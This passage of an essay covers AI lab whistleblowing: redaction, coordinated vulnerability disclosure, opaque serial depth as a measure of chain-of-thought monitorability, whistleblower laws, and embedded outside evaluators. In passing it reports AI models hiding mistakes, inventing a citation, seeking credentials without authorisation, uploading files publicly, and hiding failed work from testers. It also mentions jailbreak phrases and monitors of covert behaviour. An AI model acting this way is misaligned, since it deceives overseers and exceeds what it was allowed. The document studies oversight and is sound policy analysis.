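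Governments also misuse secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of civilians killed in it, because the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment. An appeals court still declined to find that the government had committed fraud. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Companies face no such rule when they label documents confidential.

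Even people who accept the strategic argument disagree about how much to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping secrets from the most capable states is implausible because it would take years and drive away much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would rather defend against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and they consider the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction worse than the theft of those weights by a rival superpower. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research.

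Hendrycks and colleagues also want rival states to see more of each other's projects, through inspections and perhaps AI systems that check a site and report only whether it complies with an agreement. A state that can tell an ordinary data centre from a bid for dominance is less likely to attack the wrong one. Their approach would rule out an employee disclosing dangerous weights or weapons details, but it gives much less reason to hide that a project is reckless.

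### Telling one's own government

The arguments for silence towards foreign powers do not require silence towards one's own government. In 1939 Szilard, the leading campaigner for secrecy in physics, worked with Einstein to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a nuclear weapon. An official with a security clearance can judge a fragment of information better than the employee, because the official may know what foreign services already have. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party caucus on AI in the House of Representatives plans to use its members' intelligence contacts to assess what causes AI incidents.

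An official may still do something the employee didn't want. A government that hears of a powerful weapon often wants one, although MIRI finds that the committee Roosevelt set up after the warning doesn't appear to have caused the American bomb programme to speed up later. An employee who reports that a lab's model is an alarmingly good hacker has to consider that some readers will want to use the model.

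## Removing the harmful detail before disclosing

Most of the harms discussed so far come from particular details, such as the settings of a training method, the location of a flaw, or a date that lets a foreign analyst complete a calculation. Redaction removes these details while keeping the warning, which often doesn't need them. An employee can redact a warning before deciding whom to tell, and the redacted version does less damage if it spreads further than intended.

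### Ellsberg's selection

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, is the classic example of a discloser who decided himself what to withhold. The papers were a secret 47-volume Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam, which Ellsberg had worked on as an analyst. He gave most of it to The New York Times and later to other newspapers, but kept back four volumes about diplomatic contacts with North Vietnam because he feared that publishing them could interfere with negotiations to end the war.

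Ellsberg's choice to withhold four volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the newspapers also weakened the case against publication, because part of the damage that the Nixon administration's lawyers described to the Supreme Court would have come from those volumes. Erwin Griswold, who argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

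Ellsberg knew the study well enough to judge its parts, and the most sensitive material happened to be in separate volumes. In a document from an AI lab, however, the dangerous detail and the warning may be in the same sentence. Ellsberg's care also did not protect him from prosecution under the Espionage Act, though a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

### Stating the danger and not the method

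The strictest form of redaction is to report what a model did, or what someone could do with it, without saying how it works. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, does something similar. In July 2025 it began announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it to the company responsible, giving the company, the product and the dates but no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the practice for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A typical entry in *Reporting Transparency*, its public list, gives Apple as the company, "Image Codecs" as the product, 30 October 2026 as the date of the report and 28 January 2027 as the deadline.

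In September 2026 OpenAI described six incidents in similarly general terms. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, they included models hiding mistakes, inventing a citation, seeking credentials without authorisation, and uploading files to the public internet. A rival can't build anything with such a list, but a regulator who had only the list would need to ask how often such incidents happened and how much harm they did.

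### Giving a range or a ratio

Numbers help people judge how serious a danger is, but exact ones can be useful to a spy or a rival. Giving a range instead loses little if the recipient would do the same thing at either end. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An employee who knows the exact total for a training run can write that it was above the threshold. That settles whether the law applies and gives a rival little help in estimating how efficient the training was. But if the company claims to be just below the threshold, the recipient needs the exact figure.

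Publishing a ratio can also keep a value secret. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded to concerns about Astra by writing that the computational depth of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to a Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). Depth here means roughly how many steps of a calculation have to run one after another. Pachocki disclosed no details of the design, but outsiders can't check his ratio or convert it into a value because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. A comparison with a model whose depth is public would have kept the design just as secret and given outsiders a known value to start from.

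### Describing the failed process

An employee can also describe which procedure failed and leave out the technique it was supposed to control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this in July 2026, after someone found keys to its cloud systems in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the agency admitted that its channels for reporting problems were not well defined. It also had to write a plan for such an incident while dealing with it. Readers learned what CISA needed to repair but little about how to attack it.

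This approach suits AI labs well because many of their failures are procedural. An employee who worries about a new training method can report that the lab adopted it before testing whether people could still follow the model's reasoning. An investigator can check that claim from emails and meeting records without understanding the training method. A skipped test can sound like missing paperwork, so the employee also has to explain what the test might have caught.

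### Delaying until someone fixes the flaw

Security researchers' standard practice for publishing dangerous details without helping attackers before defenders can act is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's owner, who has a fixed period to repair it. The finder publishes when that period ends, usually even if the owner has done nothing. The private report gives users some protection, and the deadline stops the owner from delaying publication indefinitely.

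The current periods at three organisations show how long such a delay lasts. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports between finders and software companies.

| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers already use the flaw; later if the repair means changing a technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers already use |
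| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest | Seven days if attackers already use the flaw; longer by agreement if a repair is hard to deploy |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its 45-day disclosure period against people who want it shorter and people who prefer silence. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, but warns that when nobody publishes responsibly, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public themselves to force a repair. An AI lab that gives its employees no way to raise a concern runs a similar risk.

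Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero usually waited another 30 days after a repair before disclosing the details, so that users could install it. It dropped the extra period on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra secrecy had little value because AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately. Other people are also more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Anthropic, which uses AI to look for flaws in other organisations' software, gives much the same reasons in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

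According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that shorter deadlines would eventually make the people who maintain software burn out and give up. Deadlines also don't guarantee repairs. On 3 November, six flaws on Project Zero's list had passed their deadlines without being fixed, and five of them were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

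#### Where delay suits AI

The procedure fits flaws in AI systems that the owner can repair, such as a weakness in the servers that hold a model's weights or a phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards. The wait can often be short. If a company runs the model on its own servers, one repair protects every user, but nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

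Delaying disclosure doesn't work against a reckless plan, because the company already knows about the plan and intends to go ahead. A 90-day wait could give it enough time to finish the training run that the employee wanted to stop. If the secret is a capability that nobody can withdraw, delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, for instance by strengthening the computer systems that a model has learned to attack.

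An employee can still use the fixed deadline, as in William Saunders's example of the 30-day wait. But a security researcher usually works outside the company that gets the report, whereas an employee who announces a deadline may be fired before the deadline passes. The recipient may also ignore the report. According to Help Net Security, the researcher who found CISA's keys got no answer to nine notification emails. The agency learned of the leak only when a journalist asked about it. From January, Anthropic will aim to go to an outside coordinator if a software maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. An employee likewise needs to have a second recipient in mind before writing to the first.

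### Publishing a measure that stands in for the secret

When the danger lies in a model's design, a company can avoid revealing the design by publishing a number that tracks the danger. The best-developed proposal of this kind concerns the chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning that people or other systems can read to monitor a model. Some designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

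Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure this. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do between one readable point and the next, counting only steps that have to wait for earlier ones. For example, a model can add four numbers in two steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the results. In their example of a tiny network, the three layers take 2, 4 and 3 steps, so the depth is at most 9. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

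In Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the organisation counts the steps somewhat differently and gives a rough formula for an ordinary language model:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(length) + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each word fragment, and length is how many fragments it can process at once. With a width of 4,096 and a length of about a million, each layer adds 48 + 20 + 17 = 85 steps, so a model with 120 layers has a depth of 10,200. A looped model that sends its data twice through the same 60 layers has the same depth, so a rival who saw only that figure couldn't tell which design the lab had used.

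In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026), Redwood Research proposes that AI companies report regularly on the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Internal prototypes would count, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by not releasing a model. Companies would give the rough spread of depths, ideally including the deepest model in substantial use and typical values for the models that staff use widely. Redwood suggests expressing each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. Anyone could then work out the baseline, which isn't possible with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4.

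Outside evaluators would verify the figures. Redwood thinks they could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report a wrong figure. Evaluators couldn't recalculate the depth from interviews alone, so the check depends on enough employees knowing the design and being willing to contradict their employer. But an employee can report a false figure without handing over the design.

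The company would also publish its method of calculating the depth, with redactions where necessary. It can do this calculation before training begins, so a warning could come before the model exists. Redwood concedes that the reports would reveal some intellectual property. Rivals who saw a sudden jump in a leading lab's figures, for instance, would learn that a much deeper design was worth trying. That is an idea hazard, though a much smaller one than publishing the design.

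The measure has weaknesses, some of which Redwood acknowledges. It doesn't account for the ordinary training that follows the first stage, which can also make a model's reasoning harder to read. Redwood attributes its high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in the measure's definition. The results also depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text by repeatedly revising a whole block. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate versions don't count as readable, but only 1.1 times if they do.

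A company that chose its own rules could therefore make its models look much safer than they are. Even an accurate ratio can mislead people who don't know what is normal. Pachocki's factor of two sounds small, but Redwood Research estimates that doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee of an AI lab wants to warn the public and has an internal memo with six facts about an unsafe training run. The table lists a decision for each fact.

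| Fact in the memo | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab began the run without the risk assessment that its published policy requires | Keep | This is the main failure, and it contains no technical information |
| In tests, the model hid failed work from its testers in 14 of 200 trials | Keep | Readers need the figure to judge the danger, and it gives rivals nothing to copy |
| The run used 38,000 chips for 71 days | Generalise to "one of the lab's largest runs" | The exact figures could help someone estimate how efficient the training was |
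| A new training method, described in full, needs 40% less computing power and makes the model's reasoning harder to follow | Generalise to "a change in training made the reasoning harder to follow" | The effect on the reasoning is part of the danger, but the method and the saving would help rivals |
| An old administrator account, named in the memo, still gives access to the model's weights | Remove | Only the people who can close the account need to know, and they need to know at once |
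| Two named reviewers asked for a pause, and the head of research refused | Generalise by leaving out the reviewers' names | The refusal matters to the public, but naming the reviewers could expose them to retaliation |

The public warning might then read: "The lab began one of its largest training runs without the risk assessment its own policy requires. A change in training made the model's reasoning harder to follow, and the model hid failed work in 14 of 200 test trials. Two safety reviewers asked for a pause, but the head of research refused."

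The training method is the omitted detail that would be most valuable to rivals. A 40% saving means the same hardware does about 1.67 times as much. By the earlier formula, that is worth about 2.3 months in the base case, before any discount for rivals that already know the method. Rivals still learn from the warning that some change to training makes reasoning harder to follow, but not which one.

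The employee could make a different choice about the trials. If few people saw the exact result, "14 of 200" might help the company find the source, so "about one in fifteen" would be safer. The account needs a separate, immediate report to the lab's security team, whatever the employee decides about the rest.

### How redaction fails

Even careful redaction can fail because readers can combine details from separate disclosures, as in the mosaic argument. The employee in the example left out the number of chips, but a colleague who warns a different journalist might include it and leave out something else. Details from a single source can also add up. An attacker would learn little from any single entry on Project Zero's list, but on 3 November, 30 of the 44 flaws awaiting repair before their deadlines were in Apple's image-handling software. That pattern could help an attacker decide where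 to start.

Blacked-out text can sometimes be recovered. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, blacked out parts of a court filing, but readers could copy the hidden text and paste it into another document. Writing a new summary is safer than covering up parts of the original.

The person redacting may also misjudge what is sensitive. A member of a lab's policy team may not realise that a single adjective identifies a training method. Leopold Aschenbrenner edited his brainstorming document before sharing it, and by his account OpenAI objected to a line he had left in. An employee can ask an expert colleague, but that brings another person into the secret. The company knows most about what would help its rivals, but it also has the most to gain from cutting too much. Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's report are a reason not to leave the decision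 entirely to the company.

Removing too much detail can also lead people to ignore a warning. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised its signatories for offering few details. The accompanying New York Times article contained only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. It found Aschenbrenner's long essay, published the same day, more persuasive.

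The signatories mainly wanted to change the rules on speaking out, so their letter needed fewer details than an accusation would. But Platformer's reaction is fairly typical of how outsiders respond to a general warning. Details that aren't secret, such as which published commitment a company broke and when, can make a warning more convincing.

A vague warning can also cause more alarm than a precise one. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge reported that the board never received one. The only ability Reuters' sources described for the project, called Q*, was solving grade-school math problems.

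The 2023 reports did not explain how a program that could do school mathematics might become dangerous, though Reuters' sources could have done so without saying anything about how Q* worked. People online filled the gap with guesses, including that OpenAI had nearly built AGI. Later press reports linked Q* to the work behind o1, which was a major advance but far short of the more excited guesses.

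## Disclosing in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator

Some warnings depend on details that redaction removes, such as the exact size of a training run or the design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. An employee can still keep these details from rivals and spies by disclosing them in confidence to a recipient bound to secrecy by law or contract.

The training method in the worked example was worth about 2.3 months to a rival that lacked it. Suppose the employee describes it to a regulator instead of a newspaper, and there is a 5% chance that it then reaches such a rival. The rival's expected gain is 0.05 × 2.3 months, or about three and a half days. The regulator also learns more than newspaper readers would from a redacted warning, because its experts can work out for themselves what the method does to the model's reasoning.

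The 5% is a guess, and the true probability rises as more people handle the report. If ten people read it and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the expected gain rises to nearly two weeks.

Confidential disclosure also has a drawback, because its value depends on what the recipient does with it. Customers, voters and staff at other labs learn nothing unless the recipient acts or publishes a warning. Rivals building similar systems don't hear about a danger they may share, so the disclosure can't make them more careful.

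### The legal routes in late 2026

Three laws already protect some confidential reports about AI labs, and a bill in the US Congress would protect more.

| Law | What an employee may report | Who may receive it | What keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Federal, state and local officials; a lawyer | The employee has to disclose in confidence, and federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime |
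| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general; federal authorities; managers or colleagues who can investigate | The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer; national authorities; the EU's AI Office; the public as a last resort | Authorities must protect the person's identity and may use trade secrets only as far as the follow-up requires |
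| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 (a bill) | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers who can act | Nothing in the bill itself |

#### The trade-secret immunity

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal a trade secret to the government from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, employees can disclose trade secrets only if the information concerns a violation of the law and they disclose it in confidence to the government, perhaps through a lawyer.

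The immunity doesn't excuse an employee who breaks into files to get the evidence. It also applies to trade-secret law, not contracts, so a company could still try to sue over a nondisclosure agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but as LawAI points out, an employee can't count on that.

The larger gap concerns dangers that don't involve breaking the law. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little coaxing, provides extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who tested it wants to tell the government. If the release is lawful, the immunity doesn't cover any trade secrets in the report.

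#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, narrows this gap by making some safety failures violations of law. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If a lab skips a risk assessment that its framework requires, an employee can therefore report a suspected violation. The federal immunity should then cover the trade secrets needed to explain the violation, if the employee reports it to an official in confidence.

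The state law also protects reports of danger where nobody has broken a rule, but only if the danger involves a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised model committing a serious crime or cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI criticised an earlier draft for leaving out a model that gives expert guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives, and the enacted law still leaves it out.

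SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may see the same danger but have less protection. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, but it exempts employers' rules on trade secrets.

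SB 53 requires companies to publish safety documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An employee who knows that a redaction hides a danger and protects no real secret can tell the attorney general which passage to ask for, without copying the document.

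The attorney general may share employees' reports with the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first give serious weight to the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. This protection is weaker than a guarantee of secrecy, so a report could reach someone the employee did not want to read it.

#### Company policies on confidential material

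A company's rules can stop someone from reporting before any court considers whether the rules are valid. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to either sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, even using publicly known facts, or give up their vested equity. It apologised and promised to drop the terms. LawAI argues that companies that don't intend to silence anyone may still write very broad agreements as a precaution, and that these also deter whistleblowers.

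The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires employers to mention its whistleblower immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, and a company that leaves it out loses some of the damages it could otherwise win from that employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing rules that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Large developers must also offer those employees an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates on the investigation.

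So a company policy that says "never share confidential information outside the company" doesn't settle whether an employee may disclose something. Employees see the policy every year in training but may never have read the statute, so they have good reason to ask a lawyer before relying on either. Lawyers are among the recipients permitted under the federal immunity.

#### The European route

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, protects people who report what they learn through their work. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Many dangerous practices that are legal in the United States may therefore breach European law.

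The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. It encrypts reports, accepts them in any official EU language, and lets people stay anonymous both when they report and when they receive updates or answer questions through a secure inbox.

The Directive also protects some people who go public. They qualify, for example, if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the Directive's conditions are met and the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive doesn't cover classified information.

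An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but European law may not protect their job. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials and to lawyers, so it doesn't cover a report to the AI Office. Giving technical secrets to a foreign authority could also raise the espionage questions discussed earlier. Describing the danger without revealing trade secrets avoids most of these problems.

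#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill would make it illegal for an employer to punish a current or former employee or contractor for making certain reports. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an AI security vulnerability as any failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An employee who knows of a security gap that exposes a lab's model weights could therefore report it even if the lab has broken no law. The definition covers only acquisition of the technology, so a phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards wouldn't count, though it might fall under the bill's separate category of dangers.

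That category covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, a LawAI piece, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider this the bill's most important improvement on existing law. They add that it probably won't protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or any disclosure to the media or watchdog groups.

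The bill doesn't require the officials who receive a report to keep it secret. It protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, and the trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company could argue that an employee who included a trade secret in a report about a danger that breaks no law acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to the dangers the bill lists.

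#### One protected channel, or a right to go public

LawAI thinks lawmakers have to balance the two interests because protecting every disclosure would be dangerous. If the law protected all employee disclosures about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of details about dangerous capabilities could also help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. LawAI therefore recommends a hotline or government office that receives reports about AI and handles them securely, preferably at an agency experienced in handling AI security information. It thinks this channel would ease the industry's worries most if it were the only route the law protected.

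Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published in July, want a way out when such a channel fails. They work for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Their amendment would protect public disclosure in any of three situations:

- the employee has reported internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
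- the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The rule would not protect disclosures of classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that without it, an employee must either stay within channels that don't work or leave them and lose all protection. They also argue that alerting the public is a lighter alternative to heavy regulation, since companies could innovate freely and people could respond when a danger appeared.

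They go too far in calling protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. Their proposal would be new for private companies, but federal employees already have some protection of this kind. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights.

The amendment bars classified information but doesn't restrict other dangerous details. An employee who feared an imminent disaster could publish a model's weapons instructions or an unrepaired flaw and still claim protection. Requiring employees to leave out details that the warning doesn't need, similar to the Directive's necessity test, would address most of LawAI's concern. The two positions would then be close, since LawAI mainly fears the release of secrets and Gitau and colleagues mainly fear that officials will ignore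 a warning.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator often understands a technical warning better than a government office does. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
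| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models and periods; employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a second assessment still needs agreement on its scope |
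| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves staff and access; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its deal with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

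The two news reports differ slightly on architecture. NDTV lists it among the things METR can't see, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. Anthropic told its staff not to share architectures with METR, which suggests that the restriction covers access as well as reports.

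That exclusion protects secrets valuable to rivals, but it means an employee worried about a new design can tell METR only about its effects. METR could still test the model or ask for a measure such as opaque serial depth. Reuters' sources described the same problem as a sticking point in the negotiations, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to the risks.

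The channel looks unusually open for most other concerns. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. But those inspectors answer to a government that can punish the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited.

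Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

#### OpenAI's four evaluators

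OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised evaluators in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed.

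Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule for Apollo's reports, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

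Apollo can't publish anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule keeps a stray remark about a secret project out of a public report, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

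OpenAI chooses which staff may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A regulator would normally hide the identity of an employee who raises a warning from the company, but contacting Apollo under these terms may reveal it.

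Transluce agreed to different terms. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report which access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, so its members can still see a problem that a redaction hides from the public.

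Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits its ability to warn outsiders, who have no other way of learning about such a model. The committee could still act on Transluce's findings, but its members belong to the organisation they would be acting against.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step but insisted that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

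#### Whether the evaluator can explain a redaction

Readers can allow for missing evidence if they know how much it mattered. METR's dealings with the labs have moved somewhat toward giving readers that information. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. In October, METR gained the right to publish about Anthropic without approval.

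Evaluators have also defended companies' redactions. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance by the reasons Anthropic had given in public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. Readers can learn something from such statements without knowing the secrets.

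An evaluator's statement is valuable only if the evaluator has checked the claims in it. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR didn't assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. When Anthropic also made heavy cuts to METR's November report, METR's right to complain about redactions held up better than its right to publish evidence.

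### How confidential channels fail

The clearest problem with confidential disclosure is that no competent recipient exists. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would list officials an employee may report to but wouldn't set up the office that LawAI recommends. California's attorney general employs lawyers, who may need outside experts to understand a warning about a training method. Experts struggle too. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

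An employee can reduce this problem by consulting an expert before reporting. Gitau and colleagues' organisation runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information.

Competence and authority don't guarantee action either. Bullock and Arnold rightly praise the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people. But the commission received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 and never uncovered his Ponzi scheme, the largest known. The people who complained couldn't tell whether it was investigating thoroughly, slowly or not at all.

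California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The suit shows that his office, which receives SB 53 reports, is willing to confront a leading lab, but not what it would do with one employee's report about a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

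#### Hacks and leaks

Anyone who collects warnings from several labs is an attractive target for spies. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email account of the US commerce secretary. The Commerce Department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which LawAI considered the natural choice to receive reports about AI. Even a security agency can be careless, as CISA's exposed cloud keys show.

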